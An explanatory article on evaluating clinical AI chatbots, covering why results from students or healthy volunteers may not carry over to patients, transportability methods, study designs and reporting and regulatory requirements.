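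Even for the people who take part, a small trial can rule out only fairly common harms. If each participant has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n participants is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% limit, the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with having seen none:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a trial of 100 participants records no harms, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 participants with no harms.

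Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events in their trial of 147 people, but 43 of those people were not assigned a chatbot. For the 44 assigned to the therapy chatbot, the upper limit on the adverse event rate is 6.6%. Only 17 of them completed all the sessions, so the limit for full use of the program is 16%. Trials designed to study safety can also be small. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in which 81 adults used a generative version of Woebot. Even with no serious harms, a group of that size could rule out only rates of serious harm above about 3.6%.

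The calculation assumes that researchers would notice any harm that occurred. In Im and Woo's table of 14 chatbot studies, 13 have no safety results. A paper that does not mention harms is weaker evidence of safety than one whose researchers looked for harms and found none, because participants who got worse may have stopped replying.

In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply after the chatbot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. This monitoring is a good reason to trust the trial's safety data more than most, but a clinic that offered the same program without anyone reading the conversations could not assume it would be equally safe.

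The upper limit also does not apply to people who could not join the trial. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of the people a trial accepts and 1 in 20 of those it excludes. In a trial with 100 participants, there would be a 90% chance that none were seriously harmed. If a fifth of a clinic's patients belong to the excluded group, about 1.1% of its patients would be harmed, roughly 11 times the rate among people like the trial's participants. A larger trial with the same exclusions would estimate the rate among eligible people more precisely, but it would not measure the rate among those excluded.

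## When a result can be carried from one population to another

Many studies include too few people who resemble the patients, but researchers can sometimes use the results from those few to estimate how a system would perform in the clinic.

In an invented example, two chatbots, system A and system B, advise people on which health service they need. System A gives detailed answers that suit confident readers, while system B asks short, plain questions first. How often each is right depends on the user's health literacy, the ability to understand and use medical information.

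| | High-literacy users | Low-literacy users | 200 students (90% high literacy) | Patients (40% high literacy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A is right | 90% | 50% | 86% | 66% |
| System B is right | 80% | 70% | 79% | 74% |

A developer who tests both systems on the students will choose A, which leads by 7 points, but B leads by 8 points among the patients. The student results are correct for students, but they don't carry over to the patients because a smaller share of the patients have high literacy. A is better when more than two thirds of users have high literacy, and B is better otherwise.

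### The defence of student samples

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether to use students as participants in experiments. *Students as Experimental Participants* (Druckman and Kam, 2009) offers a strong defence of the practice.

An experiment estimates a difference between conditions, such as how much more people support a policy after reading a persuasive message. If the message moves everyone by the same amount, it doesn't matter who takes part. Druckman and Kam simulated 1,000 experiments with each of three samples of 200 people: students, a random sample of the public, and delegates to a party convention. They set the true effect at 4 points for everyone, and the estimates from each sample averaged 4 points.

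The effect may instead depend on a personal trait, which researchers testing therapy chatbots would call an effect modifier. In a second simulation, the message moved people with unsettled opinions by 5 points and did not move people with firmly settled opinions. Since 90% of the simulated students had unsettled opinions, the average effect was 4.5 points among students, compared with 2.5 in the public and 0.5 among the delegates. Druckman and Kam attribute the discrepancy to the analysis, because a researcher who suspects that settled opinions matter can measure them and estimate how the effect varies. When they did so, the estimates from all three samples were correct on average, even though only 20 of the 200 students had settled opinions.

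On this argument, students are a problem only if the trait hardly varies among them or if the researcher does not account for it. Druckman and Kam think this happens less often than critics suppose, and they argue that the burden of proof should lie with the critics. In a 2006 American survey, students did not differ detectably from other adults in party allegiance, ideology or social trust, although they did differ in political knowledge and attendance at religious services.

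Some researchers object to treating the sample as the main threat to external validity. Experiments on political messages usually make people read or watch the message, and the effects shrink considerably when participants can choose whether to do so. A representative sample would not solve that problem, nor would it solve the similar problem in chatbot trials that pay volunteers to finish a conversation many patients would abandon.

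The 200 students include 20 with low literacy, so a developer who records literacy can see that system A is 10 points better than system B in one group and 20 points worse in the other. The developer missed this by looking only at the overall average.

But an estimate that is right on average can still be very imprecise, as Druckman and Kam acknowledge. If 200 students test each system, the 95% confidence interval for B's 20-point lead among low-literacy students runs from about −10 to 50 points. In Druckman and Kam's simulations, students gave a more precise estimate of how the effect varied than the public did, because they had placed the students at the two extremes and most of the public near the middle. Real students may well cluster at one end, which would make the estimate less precise.

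The argument has an important exception in medicine when the trait is the illness itself, because illness does not vary among healthy volunteers.

### Do effects usually differ between samples?

The best evidence for the defence comes from repeating the same experiment on different people. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) analysed 27 pairs of survey experiments. (A different Coppock led the COVID-19 study.) One experiment in each pair used a nationally representative American sample, and the other used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most of the experiments tested how a message or information changed people's attitudes.

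Earlier work had found similar average effects in paired samples. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix compared the effects within 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The effects differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). No comparison had two significant effects with opposite signs.

One possible explanation was that effects vary little from person to person. Another was that they vary with traits unrelated to who becomes an online worker. The first fitted better, because subgroup effects were close to the overall average in most experiments. If people respond similarly, almost any sample will give about the same result.

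The abstract's total of 101,745 responses overstates the amount of data. *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that this total counts some groups of respondents several times and that the analyses used 69,599 observations. None of the estimates changed.

This is good evidence about attitude experiments on American adults, but it transfers only partly to clinical AI. The convenience samples were online workers, not students, and many subgroups were small. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix warn that not every convenience sample suits every treatment. Reading a short message is also much easier than describing an illness to a chatbot and judging its answer. The medical students in the rheumatology trial gained far more from a language model than the Oxford volunteers did. This is some reason to doubt that everyone benefits equally, though the tasks differed.

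The best-known evidence that results may not carry over between populations is a review by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), *The weirdest people in the world?* They call the usual participants in behavioural research "WEIRD", for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, and report that results often vary substantially between populations. According to Neuroanthropology's summary of the review, *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), WEIRD participants tend to be outliers on traits including visual perception, cooperation and the sense of fairness.

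In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accept that psychologists recruit too narrowly but question whether some of the differences found between societies reflect deep differences in psychology. People may behave differently in economic games, for example, because they interpret the situation differently. This distinction matters much less to a chatbot developer than to a theorist of human nature, because a patient who misunderstands a question gives a misleading answer whatever the reason.

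The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix compared people within one country and measured the effects of short messages. Henrich and colleagues compared whole societies, and some of their examples concern baseline perception or behavior. Neither compared students with patients in the same city, so it would be a mistake to cite the first as proof that a chatbot tested on students will work in a clinic, or the second as proof that it won't.

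### Differences between systems and absolute accuracy

Even if Druckman and Kam are right about experiments, their argument does not justify carrying an accuracy figure from one population to another, because the figure is a descriptive claim and they explicitly exclude such claims. Their simulated students would give a badly wrong estimate of how settled the public's opinions are, but they note that experiments are not meant to produce such estimates. Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, also considers it problematic to use a study of students to describe a whole population.

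The descriptive claim "System A is right 86% of the time" can be wrong for patients even when the comparison between two systems is right. Suppose a third system, C, is right for 80% of high-literacy users and 40% of low-literacy users, 10 points worse than A in both groups.

| | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 86% | 66% |
| System C | 76% | 56% |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points |

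The student trial gives exactly the right difference between A and C, but overstates the accuracy of both by 20 points. A hospital could therefore rely on it to choose between the two systems, but not to decide whether A is safe enough to use.

### The two conditions and the formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers usually list threats to external validity without stating the conditions under which a result would carry over. They write that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper that recommends "further studies in different populations" and then suggests clinical use does much the same.

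Statisticians distinguish generalisability from transportability. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* (2024) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts heart disease in patients admitted to hospitals in Manchester. Using the model in all British hospitals is a question of generalisability, because the new population includes the Manchester patients. Using it in general practice is a question of transportability, because the two populations are separate. Applying results from healthy students to psychiatric outpatients is usually a question of transportability too.

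Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out when researchers can estimate a model's performance in patients whose outcomes they have not observed. Let Y be the outcome, X the measured characteristics, and S an indicator that equals 1 for study participants and 0 for the target population. There are two conditions:

- exchangeability: the distribution of Y given X is the same when S = 1 and when S = 0;
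- overlap: every value of X that occurs in the target population has some chance of occurring in the study.

In the example, exchangeability means that a low-literacy student and a low-literacy patient have the same chance of getting a right answer from a given system. Overlap means that the study can include people with low literacy. If both conditions hold, the expected error in the target population is

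E[ E(error | X, S = 1) | S = 0 ]

The inner part is the average error among study participants of each kind. The outer part averages those errors over the mix of people in the target population. With a few distinct groups, and accuracy in place of error, this becomes

accuracy in patients = sum over groups of (accuracy in that group of the study × that group's share of patients)

For system A, this is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.66. For system B, it is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.74. So the developer can calculate both patient figures from the students' results and a survey of literacy at the clinic, without testing either system on a patient.

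An AUC needs a different calculation because it compares pairs of people who may belong to different groups. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues provide one in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*.

#### What the conditions require in practice

Steingrimsson and colleagues use the term "prediction error modifier" for a characteristic on which a model's error depends. Literacy is one for both systems here. Their simulation shows that a correct model can still perform much worse on different people. The model had the correct form, and the relationship it described was the same in both populations. But the outcome was harder to predict for people with high values of one characteristic, and such people were more common in the target population. The average squared error was 22.5 in the study data and 45.8 in the target population, and the weighted estimate of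 the target error was also 45.8.

Exchangeability may require accounting for characteristics that the system does not use. A depression detector might analyse only text, for instance, while its accuracy depends on the writer's age, first language and medication. To apply its results to a clinic, a researcher needs those details for both the study participants and the clinic's patients.

A result may not carry over even when the two populations have the same average outcome. Suppose students and patients who give the same answers to a questionnaire have the same average severity of depression, but severity varies more among the patients. A model that predicts this average will be right on average in both groups, but its individual predictions will be further off for the patients.

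Overlap has to hold in only one direction. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, point out that every kind of patient needs a counterpart in the study, but the study may include people who never appear at the clinic. A few very literate students do not distort the result, because the formula gives them little or no weight.

Webster-Clark and colleagues add that a treatment effect can be carried over only if taking part in the study does not itself change the outcome and the treatment is the same in both settings. A chatbot may fail this condition if staff monitor it only during the trial, or if its developer later replaces the underlying model.

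### Reweighting and effective sample size

Researchers can get the same answer by giving each participant a weight equal to their literacy group's share of patients divided by its share of study participants. Each high-literacy student gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44, and each low-literacy student gets 0.60 / 0.10 = 6. The weighted students then have the same literacy mix as the patients.

This makes the results depend heavily on a few people. The 20 low-literacy students determine 60% of each patient figure, so one unusual student among them matters more than a dozen of the others. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of people in an unweighted sample that would provide the same precision:

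effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 756, so the effective sample size is 200² / 756, or about 53. The 200 students provide about as much information about the patients as 53 patients would. With fewer low-literacy students, the effective sample size would be even smaller.

| Low-literacy students among 200 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
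|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 53 |
| 10 | 12 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

If 200 students test each system, the weighted estimates are 66% (±13 points) for A and 74% (±12 points) for B. The interval for B's lead runs from about −10 to 26 points, so although reweighting has corrected the direction of the comparison, these results do not show that B is better. About 1,000 students like these, or about 250 patients, would have to test each system for an 8-point lead to be just statistically significant. Using students may still be cheaper, but it saves much less than the cost per person suggests.

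A similar loss of precision occurred when Webster-Clark and colleagues used a trial of two chemotherapy regimens for breast cancer to estimate how the regimens would compare among 46,739 women in a national registry. Only 26% of the trial participants were 60 or older, compared with 60% of the registry patients. In the trial, the six-year risk of death was 1.3 percentage points higher with one regimen than with the other (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.2). Weighting the trial participants to resemble the registry patients raised the estimated difference to 2.4 points (−0.3 to 5.5) and widened the confidence interval by more than half.

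Their first set of weights also failed to balance age properly, so they had to make the weighting model more complex. They found the imbalance by comparing the weighted trial participants with the registry patients on each measured characteristic. The original trial had recorded some tumour characteristics only coarsely, which limited how closely they could match the two groups. A chatbot study that records only age and gender would limit matching even more.

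### No participants of the right kind

Suppose all 200 students have high literacy. From their results, the researchers learn that A is right for 90% of high-literacy users and B for 80%, but they have no low-literacy students to give a weight of 6. Since low-literacy users make up 60% of the patients, A's accuracy among all patients could be anywhere from 36% (if it fails every low-literacy user) to 96% (if it is right for all of them). For B the range is 32% to 92%. Testing more high-literacy students would not narrow these ranges.

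An analyst can still use a statistical model to produce a single figure. If literacy is measured as a score instead of two categories, for instance, the analyst can fit a line to the students' results and extend it down to the patients' scores. This assumes that the line stays straight where there are no data, but a chatbot's accuracy might fall slowly as literacy declines and then drop sharply among people who cannot follow its questions.

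Gaps in overlap between the two populations are harder to see when several characteristics matter at once. A study may include older people, people with low literacy and people with severe symptoms, but no one who belongs to all three groups. The usual table of participants' characteristics lists each one separately, so it would not reveal the gap.

### When illness changes the answers

Exchangeability can fail because of the illness itself. Suppose depression makes it tiring to answer questions. In both literacy groups, accuracy falls by 25 percentage points for system B, which depends on its questions, but by only 5 for system A. In the reweighted student results, B was right 74% of the time and A 66%. Among the patients, B is right 49% of the time and A 61%.

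Here, correcting for literacy led the developer to switch from the system that was better for patients to the one that was worse. The developer could not have found the mistake in the student data, because no student was depressed. Adding depression to the list of characteristics would not help either. Exchangeability might then hold, because this difference between patients and students would be measured, but overlap would fail because the student data would still include no one with depression.

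Populations that share a diagnosis are not always exchangeable. Chekroud and colleagues' antipsychotic models, for example, failed in new trials of patients with schizophrenia. Agreement between several student studies is not enough either, because, as *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) notes, studies can agree with one another without matching the target population. Students at five universities may all type quickly and finish their conversations, while patients may not.

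#### Reweighting on a proxy

Weighting can also mislead when researchers measure the wrong characteristic. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York. If the effect depends on age, and New Yorkers are older, the researchers should reweight by age. But suppose they recorded only language proficiency, which is related to age and has no effect of its own. If proficiency differs between the cities, there are two possible explanations, which researchers may be unable to tell apart from the recorded data. New Yorkers might be older, in which case some adjustment is needed, or they might be the same age and have learned the language earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged.

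The same thing could happen with systems A and B. Suppose the clinic measures literacy with a timed reading test, and depression slows people's reading without affecting how well they understand a chatbot. Only 40% of patients score high, although 90% would have before they became ill. If the systems' accuracy depends only on understanding, A is right for 86% of these patients and B for 79%, just as among the students. Reweighting the student results to match the patients' test scores would wrongly favour B.

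Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone cannot settle whether a result carries over to another population, because the question is causal. They recommend drawing a diagram of what influences what and marking every part that may differ between the two populations. Leaving a part unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both, and a psychiatrist or patient can challenge that assumption.

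A diagram also helps to identify characteristics that the system itself influences. Patients may write less than students, but the chatbot's questions also affect how much people write, so conversation length is partly a result of the system under test. Simple reweighting works for characteristics that people have before they start using the chatbot, and conversation length is not one of them.

#### How large a difference would change the conclusion?

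Researchers cannot test exchangeability without outcomes from the target population, but they can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change a conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) does this with a single number, η. For a yes-or-no outcome, the odds in the target population equal the odds among similar study participants multiplied by e^η. Exchangeability holds when η is 0, and the failure is larger the further η is from 0.

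With a correct answer as the outcome, the method gives these results for the two systems.

| Patients' odds of a right answer, compared with students of the same literacy | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both systems | 66% | 74% |
| Half as high for both systems | 53% | 59% |
| A third lower for B only | 66% | 66% |

If illness halves the odds of success for both systems, the absolute figures are far too high but B keeps its lead. If illness affects only B, reducing its odds by about a third is enough to remove the lead. The developer can then ask clinicians whether a reduction of that size is plausible. It may well be for a chatbot that depends on patients answering many questions.

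Choosing η still requires judgement. When the outcome is the illness itself, Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest using what is known about its prevalence in the target population to decide which values are reasonable. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) uses a similar model to examine how a study's conclusion would change under larger violations of exchangeability.

### Claims that can rest on substitute participants

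A test can find faults without a representative sample. One Oxford volunteer playing a patient in Britain received the Australian emergency number, which would be wrong for a real patient too. Students can find many such faults quickly. If a fault affects one in ten students, a test with 20 of them has an 88% chance of revealing it. Finding no faults is weaker evidence about how the system will perform with patients, because some faults appear only when the user is exhausted, frightened or unable to read the text.

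Researchers can also use students for a deliberately easy test. If people who are good with computers cannot work out how to finish a questionnaire, most patients will probably struggle too. This reasoning requires some confidence that students are better at the task than patients. Students are better with menus and long instructions, but a patient may be better at answering questions about a pain that the student has only read about.

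A comparison between systems is reasonably safe to apply to patients when one system is better in every relevant group and there is good reason to expect the same of patients. A is better than C at both levels of literacy, so it is better whatever the clinic's mix of the two. The ranking of A and B reverses between the groups, so which is better depends on that mix. Developers can check their own data for such reversals before they rely on an average, although estimates from a small group may be too imprecise to show one.

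Basil advises considering the mechanism behind a result as well as the sample. If version 2 of a chatbot differs from version 1 only in that it gives the correct emergency number, a test on students is adequate to show that version 2 is better. If version 2 instead asks ten more questions, its advantage depends on users' willingness to answer them, and a test on healthy students who are paid to finish is poor evidence that patients would.

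## Study designs that bring the test closer to the patients

Developers eventually have to test on patients, but few can afford to begin with a large trial. A sensible programme starts with a one-page document and ends with a randomised trial in routine care, and each step removes an error that the earlier steps left.

### A written statement and a search for faults

Before testing, the developer should write down which patients the system is for, who will operate it, and where and at what point in care it will be used. The description should be specific enough for a researcher to know whom to recruit, such as "adults newly referred to a psychiatric outpatient clinic, who answer the chatbot's questions on their own phones before the first appointment" rather than "adults with depression". Writing the description first also stops a developer from testing on whoever is available and then describing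 the intended patients to match. The description doesn't show how well the system works, and it may be wrong about who will use the system.

A developer can test with students, actors and simulated patients to look for faults that would affect anyone, but should not quote an accuracy figure from these tests.

An early test can use real patients' words without involving a patient. Before the French insurer Alan released its chatbot, Mo, Lizée and colleagues took old conversations between patients and doctors, cut them off just before the doctor's reply, and had a physician review what Mo would have written. This tested Mo on the way patients write, but only one reply at a time, so the team used simulated patients to test whether Mo would collect the necessary facts over a whole conversation.

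Expert reviewers can also be poor substitutes for users. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, had two clinicians and two people without medical training rate the messages of two emergency triage tools. The two groups' scores were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other. When rating how far users would trust the weaker tool, the clinicians averaged almost one point higher than the lay raters on a six-point scale. Two lay raters cannot represent the public, but the result is a reason to ask lay people as well as clinicians whether a message is clear.

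### Single-gate and two-gate recruitment

The next step is to recruit from the care pathway, the route by which patients would reach the system in practice. In consecutive recruitment, researchers invite every eligible person who arrives until they have enough participants. This prevents them from picking articulate patients or skipping complicated ones.

Patients can still decline, so researchers should record every eligible patient's age and severity of illness, and the reason for not taking part if they did not. Jin and colleagues kept a similar count in Zhengzhou, so readers know that the results leave out 12 people with severe depression.

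In a single-gate study, all participants enter by the same criteria, usually a suspicion that they have the condition. Nobody knows yet who has it, and researchers test everyone with both the AI system and the reference standard. In a two-gate study, researchers recruit known cases by one set of criteria and controls by another, for example psychiatric inpatients and healthy students.

Single-gate recruitment gives a study the clinic's own prevalence and mix of mild cases and conditions that resemble the target disease, which removes most of the spectrum effect. *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1* (Hall, Kea and Wang, 2019) lists excluding unclear results as a common cause of that effect, so a chatbot study should include abandoned conversations in its analysis. Single-gate recruitment does not correct errors in the reference standard, and its results apply only to similar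 care pathways, so a sample from a specialist clinic is unsuitable for testing a tool meant for family doctors.

Two-gate studies are sometimes the only practical choice. If one person in 1,000 has a condition, a single-gate study would need to recruit about 200,000 people to find 200 cases. The best controls for a two-gate study are people whom doctors suspected of having the condition and later cleared, because this group includes people with other conditions that resemble it.

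#### Quotas for severity, age and literacy

Consecutive recruitment also yields few patients from groups that are rare in the clinic, so a study may end with only four severely depressed people. Researchers can set a quota, or minimum number, for such a group and, if needed, keep recruiting from it after the main sample is full.

An overall figure can hide very different results for the most severe cases. Heerschap and colleagues also ran their two tools on 10,030 emergency department records. The better tool rated 13% of all cases as less urgent than the reference did, but 67% of those in the most urgent category. Nearly all of these errors were off by one level.

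Quotas change the mix of participants, so researchers have to reweight the overall result to match the clinic's real proportions. Quotas also don't ensure that the people who fill them are typical of their group. For example, the severely depressed patients who agree to take part may well be those with the most energy.

### What precision costs

The number of cases a study needs depends on how precise the sensitivity has to be:

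cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

If the expected sensitivity is 0.85, estimating it to within 5 percentage points either way with 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196 cases. In a single-gate study, the number of people to recruit is 196 divided by the prevalence.

| Prevalence | People to recruit | Psychiatrist's time at one hour each, 40 hours a week |
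|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 98 weeks |
| 40% | 490 | about 12 weeks |

The clinic study costs one-eighth as much, but it is useful only for a system meant for clinics. It is not a substitute for testing a system meant to screen the general public, because the cases at a clinic will be more severe.

Even 490 people is a lot for one site to recruit. The Zhengzhou team identified 49 depressed attendees in about half a year. At that rate, one centre would need about two years to find 196 depressed people, and four centres would need six months. A margin of 10 points requires only 49 cases, which is a realistic quota for a group such as people with severe depression.

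#### Two-phase sampling

Two-phase sampling reduces the number of people who need the reference standard, which is usually the expensive part of a study. All participants use the AI system, and researchers then give the reference standard to everyone the system flags and to a random share of those it does not flag.

Suppose 4,000 people use a chatbot that screens for depression with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and 200 of them are depressed. The chatbot flags 550 people and clears 3,450. Psychiatrists interview everyone who was flagged and a random fifth of those who were cleared, so each cleared person they interview represents five.

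| | Interviewed | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, depressed | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| Flagged, not depressed | 380 | 1 | 380 |
| Cleared, depressed | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Cleared, not depressed | 684 | 5 | 3,420 |

With the weights, the sensitivity is 170 of 200 (85%) and the specificity is 3,420 of 3,800 (90%), which are the correct values. Without them, the figures would be 97% and 64%. Hall, Kea and Wang call this error partial verification bias. It also occurs in ordinary hospital records, because doctors order further tests mainly for people whose first test was positive.

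The study needs 1,240 interviews instead of 4,000, but its estimate of 30 missed cases is much less precise because it is based on six people. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity widens from about 79–89% to about 72–93%. Interviewing the first 1,240 people to arrive would give about 74–92%, so this version of the design saves no interviews for estimating sensitivity. It does estimate the positive predictive value more precisely, to within about 4 points instead of 7. Researchers concerned mostly about missed cases should interview more of the people the system clears, especially those who scored just below the cut-off.

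The same weighting works when the reference standard is human judgement. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort chatbots' recommendations by urgency. To check it, two of the researchers coded a sample of 240 recommendations, four for each chatbot at each level of urgency. They then weighted the sample to match the original proportions and found 82% agreement with the model.

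### Silent running

In silent running, a system receives live data from a clinic and researchers record its output, but nobody acts on it. Researchers later compare the output with what the patients turned out to have.

Testing a system on real patient records without showing staff its output removes errors that come from tidy research data. Real records have missing fields and late test results, and few patients are left out because they were too ill to volunteer. The hidden output also cannot influence staff diagnoses, whereas AMIE's list may have influenced them in Boston.

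Staff do not see the system's output during silent running, so it cannot show whether they would ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Partial verification can also occur, because doctors do not investigate every patient for every condition. Researchers can prevent this by giving a random share of patients the full reference standard. They also have to decide in advance what to do if the system flags a suicidal patient whom staff have missed. A clinician outside the study could review the most serious flags each day.

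Silent testing does not suit chatbots well. Giese, a medical-device consultant, points out in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) that a silent chatbot cannot take part in the conversation. Parts of a chatbot can still run silently, though. For instance, a suicide-risk detector could read messages that patients exchange with human staff.

### Supervised roll-out and a trial in routine care

For a whole chatbot, the closest equivalent is a supervised roll-out. Lizée and colleagues released Mo in three stages over four months in 2024. Alan's employees used it first, then a small share of members with specially trained doctors supervising, and then half of the members. Each stage lasted until Mo met preset targets for safety and stability. A doctor who hid one of Mo's messages had to take over the conversation, and the team switched Mo off for psychological emergencies.

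A staged, supervised roll-out exposes few patients to the chatbot's first mistakes. But it tests the chatbot and its supervisors together, so researchers should score each of the chatbot's messages before any correction. They can then reduce supervision gradually, for example by having doctors read a random tenth of the conversations.

Researchers should also write a stopping rule before the first patient takes part. For example, they could pause the study at the second seriously unsafe reply among the first 100 patients, assuming each patient receives at most one.

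| True rate of seriously unsafe replies | Chance that the study pauses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 patients | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 20 | 96% |

This rule reliably stops a very unsafe chatbot but would usually miss one that endangers 1 patient in 100. A stricter rule that pauses at the first unsafe reply would stop 10% of studies of the safest chatbot in the table.

The last design is a randomised trial in routine care, which assigns the system to patients or clinics at random. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the clinics eventually get the system but start in random order. Randomisation removes the error that comes from patients who would have improved anyway, and the routine setting includes busy staff and patients who give up. The result still applies only to the version of the system tested and the people allowed to join.

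The right comparison group depends on who needs the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes sham controls that match a mental health device except for its therapeutic element, because people in such trials often improve on a placebo. A sham control tests whether the therapy works, but a clinic deciding whether to buy the device needs a comparison with usual care. A convincing sham chatbot may also be hard to build, since ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as a therapy chatbot in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

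### Risk, speed and changing models

Developers often object that testing on patients is dangerous, slow and out of date by the time the results appear.

Testing a clinical AI system with patients can put them at risk, but excluding them from the study only delays that risk until after release, when there may be no doctor reading the messages. Supervision and stopping rules make patients' first use of the system safer. For a few patients, such as those in immediate danger, it may still be right to delay testing, as long as the developer doesn't offer them the system in the meantime.

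Testing with patients can be fairly quick. Lizée and colleagues collected all their trial data in three weeks, and Google's much larger appointment trial took about half a year. Both trials ran inside a service patients already used, and neither needed a psychiatric interview for every participant. Finding patients evidently did not hold up either trial, so a developer without such a service may save more time by working with one than by recruiting students.

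The third objection is the strongest. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed requests less than five months later, two of their 15 chatbots were no longer available from the service the team had used. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, a health-policy researcher, told a public hearing that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their methods.

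A study of an old model is equally out of date whether it tests students or patients, so the model's age is not a reason to test on students. Some findings about patients will probably still apply to newer models. If many patients stop answering after the eighth question, they will probably also stop partway through when a newer chatbot asks 20.

A study can also test several models to see whether its results depend on which one is used. Giese describes a 2026 trial in which the company Limbic put the same safety and reasoning software around four language models. The models varied in quality on their own but performed similarly with the software. This suggests that some results hold when the model changes, at least for a system that tightly controls what the model can do.

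#### Bridging studies

A bridging study tests the same version of a system on substitute participants and patients at the same time, with the same tasks and scoring. The term comes from drug regulation, where a small extra study can show whether trial results from one region hold in another. A bridging study of a chatbot directly measures the difference in performance between students and patients, so researchers don't have to assume that the two groups are exchangeable.

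Small bridging studies can detect only large gaps in accuracy between students and patients. With 100 students and 100 patients and an accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 490 people in each group.

One comparison also does not show that the gap between students and patients will stay the same after an update. Researchers can check this by testing the old and new versions on both groups to see whether the update helps patients as much as it helps students. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about 16 points, so a developer would have to combine results from several updates. If students and patients keep responding alike to small changes, such as clearer wording, the developer has some grounds for testing the next small change on students alone.

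### What reporting guidelines ask about participants

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should disclose. In 2022, *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* found that just under half of the abstracts did not give the numbers of people with and without the condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since set minimum reporting standards for such studies, building on a general checklist from 2015.

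Other reporting guidelines include TRIPOD+AI (2024) for prediction models, TRIPOD-LLM (2025) for language models in health care, CHART (2025) for chatbots that give health advice, and DECIDE-AI (2022) for the first small studies of decision support in live care. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models, not for reporting them.

| Guideline | What it asks about participants |
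|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Intended use and place in the workflow; who was eligible; how, where and when researchers found them |
| TRIPOD+AI | Target population, intended users and care setting; eligibility; how representative the data are |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Intended use and users; where the data came from |
| DECIDE-AI | How researchers recruited patients and, separately, the staff who used the system |
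| CHART | Mostly the model, the prompts, the source of the questions and the grading of answers |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the participants and data could bias the result, and whether they match the reader's own question |

The 2015 STARD list is particularly useful for judging external validity. It includes items for reporting whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series, how severe the cases were, and what other diagnoses the non-cases had. Readers can use these facts to work out the likely direction of the spectrum effect.

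None of these reporting guidelines is legally binding, although journals can require authors to complete a checklist. They also don't require a realistic sample. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it follows the core principles of STARD-AI, and it used 25 patients with each of two cancers, a ratio the researchers chose. Weilnhammer and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM in a study with no patients. Both papers disclosed this. A completed checklist therefore shows that a study disclosed its methods, but gives little indication of whether its result will hold in a clinic.

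PROBAST+AI comes closest to rating external validity, because it assesses applicability separately from risk of bias. A well-run study of a prediction model in students could have a low risk of bias but still raise serious concerns about applicability to an outpatient clinic.

### What the FDA requires

Medical device laws set the binding rules. In the United States, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In the indications for use, the maker names the condition and the patients the device is for. According to the FDA's executive summary, clinical evidence for a mental health device includes prospective, well-controlled trials that support those indications, with an analysis plan for the intended population. Regulations already require clinical trials for some digital therapies that do not use AI.

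The FDA also treats a change of users as important, even if the software stays the same. A maker that wants to sell a cleared prescription device over the counter would probably need a new submission, since patients may need different instructions than doctors do.

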